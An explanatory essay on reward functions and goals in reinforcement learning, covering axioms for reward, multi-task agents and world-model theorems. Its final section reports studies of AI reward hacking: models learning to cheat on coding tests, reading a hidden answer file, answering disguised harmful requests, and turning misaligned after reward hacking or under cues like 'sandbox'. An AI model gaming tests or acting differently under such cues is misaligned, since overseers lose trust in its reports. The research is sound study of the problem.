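| 3 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 326 | 32 | 5 |
| 8 | 109,601 | 256 | 8 |

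Levina and colleagues merge states that have the same subtasks remaining, which corresponds to moving from the second column to the third. The agent then learns one policy for each subtask and reuses it wherever that subtask comes up, so the number of policies grows only as fast as the last column. To choose the next subtask, the agent compares the fewest steps it has ever needed to finish after each option. In one example, it has finished in 12 steps after fetching box 1 first and in 10 after fetching box 2 first, so it starts with box 2. The table of these step counts still grows exponentially, but each entry is a single number instead of a value for every position and action.

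Learning the subtasks separately brings back the problem of end values. In one test by Levina and colleagues, the agent steers a ball that has to touch other moving balls, and it may need to slow down before one touch to be well placed for the next. The researchers therefore reward a completed subtask only after the episode ends. The reward is 1 if the whole episode was as short as the best one so far, and usually less if it was longer. When they gave 1 for every completed subtask instead, the agent settled on worse policies.

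Levina and colleagues' method learned fastest in this test and in two gridworlds, with ten random seeds per method. On the delivery task, the standard machines ran out of memory with more than five packages, while the new method handled eight. Levina and colleagues claim that their method finds the best solution in deterministic environments, so the claim doesn't cover a robot whose moves sometimes fail.

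### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from what the designer wants to happen, rather than from policies. They assume that she has preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then prove that a Markov reward function can represent those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
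|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ |

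The first four, the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, guarantee that a utility function u exists whose expected value matches her preferences. She could then reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. The discount γ may vary from step to step, but it must lie between 0 and 1.

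**Completeness** requires that, for any two outcomes, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This seems reasonable because an agent has to do something. But *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people can't compare, and questions what common scale could measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. Someone indifferent between the two should prefer the breakfast if it becomes slightly better. If they don't, they may have no ranking of the two, and a reward function would impose one.

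Transitivity is less disputed. Experiments show that people often make inconsistent choices, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is a separate question from what the goal is.

The case for independence is that an outcome you would get either way shouldn't affect your choice. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The Allais paradox is the best-known challenge to this. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under independence the preference shouldn't change.

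Limits on averages also violate independence. Suppose a robot must spill at most 10% of its coffees on average and should otherwise deliver as many as possible:

| Plan | Deliveries per hour | Spills | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Fast | 8 | 20% | No |
| Half careful, half very slow | 4 | 5% | Yes |
| Half fast, half very slow | 5.5 | 10% | Yes |

The very slow plan makes 3 deliveries an hour without spilling any. In a mixture, a coin toss each day decides which of two plans to follow, and spills are averaged over days. The designer prefers the careful plan to the fast one, but she prefers a mixture of the fast and very slow plans to a mixture of the careful and very slow plans. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same kind.

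Some concerns about risk are consistent with independence. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, describe one investment that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, and another that gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, but an investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 should prefer the first. A designer can express this preference by counting the loss of 20 as, say, a loss of 45, which reduces the second investment's expected value to 0.5. Li and Czarnecki instead propose listing the events that matter and ranking policies by the probabilities of those events. The designer can then limit the probability of a large loss, though such a limit can violate independence in the same way as the limit on spills.

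Continuity fails if one goal has absolute priority, as when a designer wants the safest policy and considers speed only to break ties. No gain in speed would then justify even a small added chance of an accident. Most people will cross a road to buy a coffee, though, which suggests that they don't give safety absolute priority. Even when safety does have absolute priority, a large enough penalty for accidents gives the right policy in a known environment with finitely many states and actions. If the safest policy has an accident rate at least 0.001 below every less safe one, and speed can never add more than 100 to the return, any penalty above 100,000 is enough. In another environment the gap might be a millionth, and the same penalty would be too small.

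The argument for the fifth axiom is that past events shouldn't reverse a preference about what comes next. The two-switch task violates the axiom because "up" is better at the second switch after "up" but worse after "down". Bowling and colleagues give another example, in which the agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average therefore wants the agent to choose the opposite. Adding the first reward to the state makes it possible to reward that choice, much as tracking the running total did for the agent with a points target.

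### One number or several?

Silver and colleagues argued that a single number is enough even when an agent has several objectives, because the number can be a weighted combination of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums can miss the solution a designer wants. Suppose that in a day a robot can bring ten cups to lab A, ten to lab B, or four to each. If a cup for A has weight w and a cup for B has weight 1 − w, one of the first two plans is always worth at least 5, while the third is always worth 4. So no weights lead the robot to serve both labs, even if the designer cares most about whichever lab gets fewer cups.

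She can still do it with a single reward. If the state includes the number of cups each lab has received, she can give a reward equal to the smaller number at the end of the day. The three plans are then worth 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore rules out fixed weights for each cup, but not scalar rewards in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also raise the harder case of absolute priorities. They further argue that an agent with a separate reward for each objective can adapt faster when the weights on those objectives change, because it can learn about several possible trade-offs at once. An agent that has seen only the combined reward has to start learning again. In their view, even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, it would bring unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

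Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They are right mathematically, but an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing when they conflict. According to Bowling and colleagues, every goal that can be expressed with several rewards but not with one violates at least one of the five axioms. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether that counts against the goals or against the axioms.

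*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* credits the reward hypothesis with leading to valuable research, but says designers should know which axioms they accept when they write a reward function. It suggests also considering other ways to describe goals, including constraints, attitudes to risk and logical formulas.

### Does utility apply to a step, a day or an average?

If a designer values outcomes by a rule other than a weighted sum, she also has to decide what the rule applies to. Suppose she again counts the cups that the worse-served lab gets. The robot makes one round in the morning and another in the afternoon:

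| Plan | Applied to long-run averages | Applied to each day | Applied to each round and added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each day and give one lab ten cups | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four cups to A in the morning, four to B in the afternoon | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One cup to each lab on both rounds | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each column has a different best plan. The designer can express the last two rules as a reward, as long as the state includes the day's cups. But no reward for a day's events can make the coin toss better than both of its outcomes, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' rewards.

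Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that a single problem may need several of these rules at once. In their example, an employer assigns three people to three tasks with toxic substances. A high dose in one day can do harm, and so can a moderate dose every day for a month. The penalties rise steeply around 25 units a day and 400 a month. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker gets 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 over 30 days, above the monthly level. The next most skilled worker would get 28 units a day on the same task, above the daily level.

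Mertens and colleagues trained agents with a rule for each day, for each month, for the long-run average, and for all three combined. Under the daily rule, workers mostly stayed on the tasks that suited their skills. The monthly rule led to frequent switching, which kept all three workers near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily level. Under the long-run rule, the agent protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third, and the combined rule made this worse. Mertens and colleagues conclude that three workers aren't enough to do this work safely, which the daily or monthly rule alone might not have revealed. They call the experiment a proof of concept. It used three random seeds and a different algorithm for each rule, so some of the differences between rules may come from the algorithms.

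### Goals as a language

Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences. In their comparison, the meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces. Two reward functions can look different and mean the same thing, as can a sentence in the active voice and its passive version. One of their examples is potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy.

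Abel and Ho list eleven ways to describe goals and compare what each can express and how easy it is to use. Average reward, constraints, absolute priorities and temporal logic can all express goals that Markov rewards can't, but Markov rewards work better with dynamic programming than absolute priorities do. Abel and Ho also overstate the 2021 result by claiming that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a designer can express any set of acceptable policies there by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

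A designer can't always combine two tasks by combining their solutions. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large piece of cheese by way of a small blue piece on one side, and the best route by way of a small pink piece on the other. If it averages the two routes, it walks straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

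## From the agent's side, are many tasks different from one?

Mathematically, many tasks are no different from one, because a designer can combine any set of them by adding a label for the current task to the state and maximising the average return. Combining tasks does change what the agent should do when it can't see the label, because it has to find out which task it has. Combining them also matters when one network of limited size has to learn them all, because the tasks compete for its capacity. An agent that succeeds at enough different multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to have each effect, which an agent with a single task may not need to know.

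### Turning several tasks into one

Suppose the coffee robot also delivers parcels. Each morning a dispatcher chooses coffee with probability 0.7 or parcels with probability 0.3, and a screen on the robot shows the choice. The state of the combined problem is the robot's ordinary state plus the word on the screen, and the payoff rule uses that word to decide which rewards apply. This is an ordinary Markov decision process whose first random event is the choice of task. Its expected return is

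J = 0.7 × V(coffee) + 0.3 × V(parcels)

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, formulates the general case as a single policy that takes the task as an input and maximises expected total reward, averaged over tasks and environments. For a language model, the prompt specifies the task.

Because the robot can read the screen, it can follow one policy on coffee days and another on parcel days. The best J is therefore the weighted sum of the best values of the two tasks. (With the two prizes, a single action had to serve both components of the reward.) The weights don't affect the best policy as long as both are above zero. If the dispatcher chooses coffee nine days in ten, J changes, but the robot should do the same as before on each kind of day.

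This assumes that the robot has room for a separate policy for each label, and that the days don't affect one another, as in Hutter's factorizable environments. If how the robot finished today's parcels affected which task it got tomorrow, it might have to accept a lower return today, as with the two doors.

A designer can also split one task into many. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines the composition of two tasks as a new task in which a biased coin picks one of them at the start of each trial. Hernández-Orallo can also decompose any task that he can write in this form. For example, adding two numbers splits into sums of the form 0 + x and all other sums.

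The number of tasks therefore depends partly on how they are described. Meta-World, a widely used benchmark, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it. The positions of the objects and goals also vary within each task. A designer could count every position as a separate task, or all 50 tasks as one.

### When the agent can't see the label

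Suppose there are two tasks. In task A, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, and in task B the rewards are swapped. The task is A with probability 0.6, and the agent can't see which one it has.

An agent without memory has to treat every round alike. If it chooses a with probability p, its average reward per round is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. It does best by always choosing a, which averages 0.6 per round but earns nothing in task B, however long the task lasts.

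Now suppose that the task stays the same for T rounds and the agent remembers its rewards. It tries a once, carries on if it gets 1, and switches to b if it gets 0. It gets T in task A and T − 1 in task B, so its average return is

0.6T + 0.4(T − 1) = T − 0.4

| Rounds | Label visible | Label hidden, with memory | Label hidden, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 6 |
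| 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 60 |

An agent with memory loses 0.4 reward in total when the label is hidden, no matter how long the task lasts. The weights now affect its behaviour too. If task A had a probability of only 0.3, the agent should start with b.

As with Hutter's unknown function, the agent may have to give up some reward now to learn something useful. Suppose a third action, c, always gives 0.7. For a single round, c is the best choice. Over two rounds, choosing c twice gives 1.4, while trying a and then adapting gives 1.6.

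The agent carries what it learns in each round into the next, so from its side the T rounds are one problem. A designer might still regard each round as a separate episode, because she resets the environment after each one and nothing the agent does can change the task. If she judges the first episode by its own return, choosing *a* looks like a mistake. If she wants the agent to treat the episodes separately, she has to erase its memory between them.

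Here the agent's state can include the probability that the task is A instead of the agent's full history. This probability starts at 0.6 and moves to 1 or 0 as soon as the agent has tried a or b. Zhu points out that even an agent that sees the full physical state can use past experience to identify which environment it is in.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to adapt in this way. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) compares it with ordinary multi-task training on the robot-arm benchmark. In the multi-task version, the agent sees the task's label and the goal's position. In the meta-learning version, zeros replace the goal's coordinates. The agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five new ones after ten practice episodes. Of the two methods tried, RL² gives the policy its whole history of states, actions and rewards, while MAML looks for starting weights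 that a few training updates can adapt to a new task. McLean and colleagues describe both methods' results as modest. These tasks are much harder than the example with two actions, where one try identifies the task and the agent already knows what to do in each.

Hernández-Orallo shows that memory can change what counts as a good solution. In one of his examples, an agent has to output the same long text in every trial, and it sees the correct text after each one. With only one trial, the shortest program that succeeds must contain the text in compressed form, but with many trials and a memory, the program only needs to copy the text from the previous trial. He notes that experimenters can't reset an animal between trials, and that IQ test designers try to choose questions that don't help people answer the others.

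The label also matters during training. When Nauman and colleagues removed the input that showed their agents which reward function applied, performance on 18 simulated tasks fell significantly. Three ways of supplying this information worked about equally well. An agent that can't tell its tasks apart has to rely on what they have in common. In training, this includes always being scored, which the next section discusses.

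### When tasks share a network

With a visible label and unlimited capacity, one agent can do as well on every task as a specialist would. A network of limited size may have to do worse on one task to do better on another. Suppose the highest possible returns on two tasks are 100 and 1, and training can produce either of these networks:

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Raw average | Average after dividing by each maximum |
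|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Y | 95 | 1 | 48 | 0.975 |

X has the higher raw average, but Y is far better once each return is divided by its maximum. If a larger network could reach returns of 100 and 1 together, it would be best on both measures, so the designer wouldn't have to choose.

Both averages involve a choice about how much each task matters. If the returns are in dollars, network X earns more, but if a return of 1 on task 2 means that the robot keeps the fire exit clear, the designer probably wants network Y. Dividing each return by the maximum for its task gives task 2 a hundred times the weight of task 1. To do this, she also has to know the maximum, which she often doesn't before training.

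The history of Meta-World suggests how much the scale of rewards can matter. At some point its maintainers replaced all its reward functions, and researchers went on comparing results from the two versions. In the old version, the reward per step for picking up and placing an object ran from slightly below 0 to about 1,200. In the new version, the rewards for every task lie between 0 and 10. McLean and colleagues trained several multi-task methods on both versions with ten random seeds. These are the success rates for three methods of sharing a network among tasks:

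| Method | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

An earlier publication reported 88.7% for MOORE on the ten tasks and 71.8% for soft modularisation, a lead of almost 17 points for MOORE. The figure for soft modularisation matches what McLean and colleagues got with the old rewards. When both methods use the new rewards, the lead disappears.

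McLean and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to the similar scale of the new rewards, which makes it easier for a network to estimate values for all the tasks. They found much lower error in those estimates with the new rewards. However, if the error is squared, as is usual, shrinking the rewards by a factor of 120 makes it 14,400 times smaller, even if the estimates are no better in relative terms. The new reward functions also differ from the old ones in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

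Tasks can also interfere with each other when an update that improves the network on one task makes it worse on another. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the network's weights to improve on a task. Two gradients conflict if they point partly in opposite directions. One method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part before it combines the updates. PCGrad and soft modularisation were the two best methods on the ten tasks.

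McLean and colleagues trained a standard method on sets of 10, 25 and 50 tasks, and its success rates were lower on the larger sets. They think the network's limited capacity is the likely cause. But the sets also contain different tasks, so some of the difference may come from harder tasks. For the set of 25, they combined 12 tasks that an agent had solved in earlier training with 13 that it hadn't.

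Extra tasks can help as well. Nauman and colleagues trained agents on simulated humanoid tasks, then left out one additional reward function at a time to measure its contribution. Individual reward functions changed performance on the main task by between −5% and +10%, averaging +2%. Reward functions whose gradients conflicted more often with the main task's tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51. A reward very similar to the main one probably adds little beyond what the agent already learns, but the correlation doesn't show that the conflict itself is useful.

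Network capacity mattered here too. In another of their tests, a network with 2.5 million parameters benefited from the additional rewards, but one with 0.3 million did not. They also used four tasks for a simulated dog to try to separate two possible benefits of training on several tasks. An agent with one main task learned better when it received the other tasks' experience, and also when it kept its own experience but learned from the other tasks' rewards. Full multi-task training, which provides both, worked best.

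### Combining tasks by tolerance

Hernández-Orallo questions whether averaging scores from different tasks makes sense. On one task, agents' scores might range from 0 to 0.1, and on another from 0.5 to 1. He suggests setting a tolerance ε for each task and calling a policy acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 − ε. The designer can then compare tasks by difficulty, which he defines roughly as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy. If she wants two tasks to count equally, she can choose tolerances that make them equally difficult.

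In the example with two networks, she could require at least 90% of the maximum return on each task. Network Y passes both, while X fails the second. The result is the same whether the returns are in dollars or cents.

If she sets one tolerance for the average instead, the easier task dominates. In Hernández-Orallo's example, a simple policy scores 0.8 on an easy task and another simple policy scores 0.4 on a hard one. With equal weights, the agent gets 0.6 by switching between them. If the tolerance is 0.4, that is acceptable, so the agent has no reason to get better at the hard task. With a tolerance of zero, it must do both tasks perfectly, and the weights make no difference unless one of them is zero. We saw the same result for an agent with a visible label and unlimited capacity. (A tolerance above zero also lets an agent do terribly in a few cases, provided it does well in most.)

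He also defines when one task covers another. With zero tolerance, task 1 covers task 2 if adding task 2 to the mixture doesn't make a good policy any harder to find. An agent that can do all sums without a zero can also do 0 + x, so adding the 0 + x sums doesn't make the task harder. The 0 + x sums don't cover the others, because an agent can solve them all by repeating x.

Whether the agent can tell the parts of a task apart may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a job has two consecutive parts, and each requires the agent to find a 10-bit program. If the agent can see which part is going well, it can search for the two programs separately, trying at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 of them. If it can see only whether the whole job succeeded, it may have to try 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Similarly, a mixture of two tasks that look alike can be much harder than either task alone.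 Hernández-Orallo presents these as definitions and arguments rather than experimental results, and he acknowledges that difficulty, as he defines it, can take a lot of computation to calculate.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough multi-step goals must have learned one.

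The setup assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function. The goal names states to reach or actions to take now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the longest sequence is the depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

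The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider who can give goals to such an agent and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

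| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The agent in the third row may succeed only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, but the outsider can still get an accurate estimate because the goals are so long. In the last row, the error can be twice the probability itself. An agent may therefore be good at long goals without knowing much about rare events.

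### How the proof works

In effect, the outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to push the door ten times. In the first, the door must open at most r times, and in the second, more than r times. The robot must commit to one of them with its first action, say by moving left for the first and right for the second.

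At r = 6, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so moving right is best. At r = 7, it opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so moving left is best. The outsider can infer from this switch that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two goals to the sequence, one for pushing the door and one for the result. Counting the first action, ten pushes need a depth of 21 and 25 pushes need a depth of 51.

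For this to work, the agent only needs to be good at a small family of such bets, not at every possible goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method finds the world model from a policy and its goals.

They conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must learn a world model, even if the designer never builds one in. The theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains the information in such a model, because an outsider can recover it from the agent's choices. They point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses this information to plan.

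### Myopic agents

Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that care only about the next step. If every goal requires the agent to reach some state immediately after its first action, an agent can be optimal for all such goals even if we can't infer any useful bound on any transition probability from its choices.

For example, a robot's goal is to make a lamp light at the next step, and it can press a left or a right button. If it presses the left one, an outside observer learns that this button is at least as likely to work as the other, but not the probabilities, which could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. The robot only needs to know which button is better, not by how much, because it has no later steps to plan for.

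### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. For each amount of training, they estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices and compared them with the true ones, repeating the experiment ten times.

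Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its failure rate as the theorem defines it was 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was no more than 4%. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this environment. The environment had only 20 states, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a robot or a language model.

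### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and that see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent can hide what it knows by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin whenever it gets one of the bets, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but we can't infer anything about the door from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. His bound is also looser, with a largest possible error of about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0 and a depth of 51.

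Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without observing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

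Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. In the original proof, each bet combines many alternatives. For example, there are 120 orders in which a door can open exactly seven times in ten pushes, and each order is a separate sequence of goals. He uses bets with only two sequences, such as one opening against several failures in a row.

Suppose the door opens with probability 0.3. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343, so an optimal agent prefers them to one opening. Four failures in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so it prefers the opening. From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is eventually faster than 1/√n.

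### Agents trained on one task

An agent trained on one task reveals much less. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, the coffee robot should take the long way whenever the short cut has more than a 20% chance of a spill. Taking the long way therefore shows that the chance is at least 20%, but not whether it is 30% or 90%. The robot may have estimated the chance accurately, or it may have learned only which way to turn when it leaves the kitchen.

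To recover the probability, an outsider would have to give the robot other goals, such as crossing the crowded room ten times, with a fresh cup each time, and spilling at most r of them. The robot would also have to be good at those goals. If it can only deliver coffee, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Success at one task isn't enough to prove that the robot has a world model, though it may still have one.

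Training on many tasks doesn't automatically meet the theorem's condition either. An agent that does perfectly on 90% of its goals and fails on the rest has a high average score, but its failure rate in the theorem's sense is 1. The agent must do well on a suitable variety of goals, regardless of how many tasks the designer counts. If a single task includes an instruction that changes between episodes, the theorem applies to it just as it would to a set of separate tasks labelled with those instructions.

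## Does a trained agent pursue the payoff, the intended task or something else?

A trained agent can pursue the payoff, the intended task or something else, and its behaviour in training often fits all three. Researchers have found agents that earn their reward without doing the intended task, and skilled agents that pursue something that isn't part of the payoff rule. They disagree about whether training on many scored tasks makes an agent care about the score itself. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such training can make language models follow their grader more closely, but not that the models value reward for its own sake.

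### One delivery, three objectives

Most of the theory so far is about which policy is best for a given payoff rule. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour earns a high reward in the training environment, and several different objectives can produce that behaviour. The learned objective is the one the agent actually pursues.

The coffee robot's designer wants coffee to reach the person who ordered it, but her rule rewards putting a cup down in the lab. Suppose that in every training run, that person sits in the lab beside a red table, and the robot learns to put cups on the red table. Here is where a robot would take the cup under each objective:

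| Conditions | Intended task | Payoff rule | "Put cups on the red table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| The person moves to the library | Library | Lab | Lab |
| The red table moves to the corridor | Lab | Lab | Corridor |
| Both move | Library | Lab | Corridor |

Under the training conditions, all three objectives earn the same return, so more training of the same kind can't separate them. We can tell all three apart only if both the person and the table move.

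In reward hacking, the agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The two problems need different remedies. If the robot delivers coffee to a lab that the person has left, the designer can rewrite the rule so that it rewards reaching the person. If the robot follows the red table into the corridor, she has to move the table during training instead, because the rule already gives no reward for a cup in the corridor.

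### Reward without the task

The racing agent that endlessly circles through a checkpoint is hacking its reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common source of such failures in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Payoff rules often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Passing the checkpoint is useful only for finishing the race, but the rule rewards it as if it were part of the goal.

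Language models that learn to program often get their reward from automated tests, but a program can pass tests without solving the problem. The ImpossibleBench benchmark makes this easy to measure because its tests contradict the task. For example, if the task is to add two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, a program can pass only by cheating.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used this benchmark to study gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model. They trained the model by reinforcement learning in coding environments where it could earn reward by cheating. Its cheating rate on one part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%.

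They also trained versions of the model to follow five rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before putting them through the same coding environments. These versions learned to cheat on the coding tasks too, and continuing to reward them for following the rules didn't reduce the cheating. But they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks whose prompts reveal how the answer will be scored, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". A model's learned objective may therefore vary between situations.

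In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. The models with rules learned to answer these requests more slowly, but after 120 training steps they did so about as often as the model without rules. They reasoned that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. The rules still shaped these models' written reasoning but no longer did much to prevent the behaviour.

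How often a model cheats also depends on how hard it is to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models playing Wordle, a word-guessing game, on a computer that also held a file with the answer. At the easiest of six levels the file was easy to reach, and at the hardest it was encrypted and buried among many folders. Two models used the file in all 30 runs at the easiest level and never at the harder ones. The other three used it less often as it became harder to reach. A model that doesn't cheat in a test may just not have found an easy way to do so.

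### Skill at the wrong goal

In the best-known case of goal misgeneralisation, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned instead to run to the right through the level, which had led it to the coin in training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the problem in Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels so that agents learn general skills. The agents still failed after slight changes to the games. More varied training reduced these failures by letting the agents distinguish the reward from things that usually accompanied it.

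*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with an agent becoming incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. A better model of the environment would probably help an incompetent agent, but it can make goal misgeneralisation worse by letting the agent plan more effectively for the wrong goal. With a better map, for instance, the coffee robot would find the red table sooner, wherever it was.

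A few unusual levels may not be enough to correct the problem. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99 levels out of 100 and somewhere else in the last one. An agent that always runs right gets an average return of 0.99, so a designer who maximises that average has little left to improve.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different training objective, minimax regret, which aims to make an agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 1 on the unusual level, no better than an agent that never collects a coin.

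The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret. In gridworld tests, methods based on regret were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find a policy that minimised the maximum regret. A designer who uses these methods still needs some levels where the coin is somewhere else.

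### The same behaviour under a different instruction

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can affect how a model behaves on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reward hacking on programming tasks led to some other misbehaviour, including deception. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

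Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by modifying training prompts so that they ask for the unwanted behaviour (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). For instance, if the example programs pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs, the prompt asks for code that does this. The model can then learn to write such programs when asked without learning to write them otherwise.

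Wichers and colleagues report that inoculation prevents models from learning the unwanted behaviour and doesn't substantially harm the intended skills. The instructions that most strongly produced the behaviour before training also worked best as inoculation. Their models learned by imitating examples, but a designer can use the same idea in reinforcement learning by changing only the request and keeping the tests and rewards the same. If the model then learns something different, the payoff rule alone doesn't determine its learned objective.

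The unwanted behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The copies then gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including a benign one.

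*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures a similar effect with an invented token in the training prompts instead of an open request. The researchers asked trained models for synonyms of the token and tested the most common ones as cues. These are the misalignment rates for one model, on questions similar to its training data and on other questions:

| Cue in the prompt | Similar questions | Other questions |
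|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

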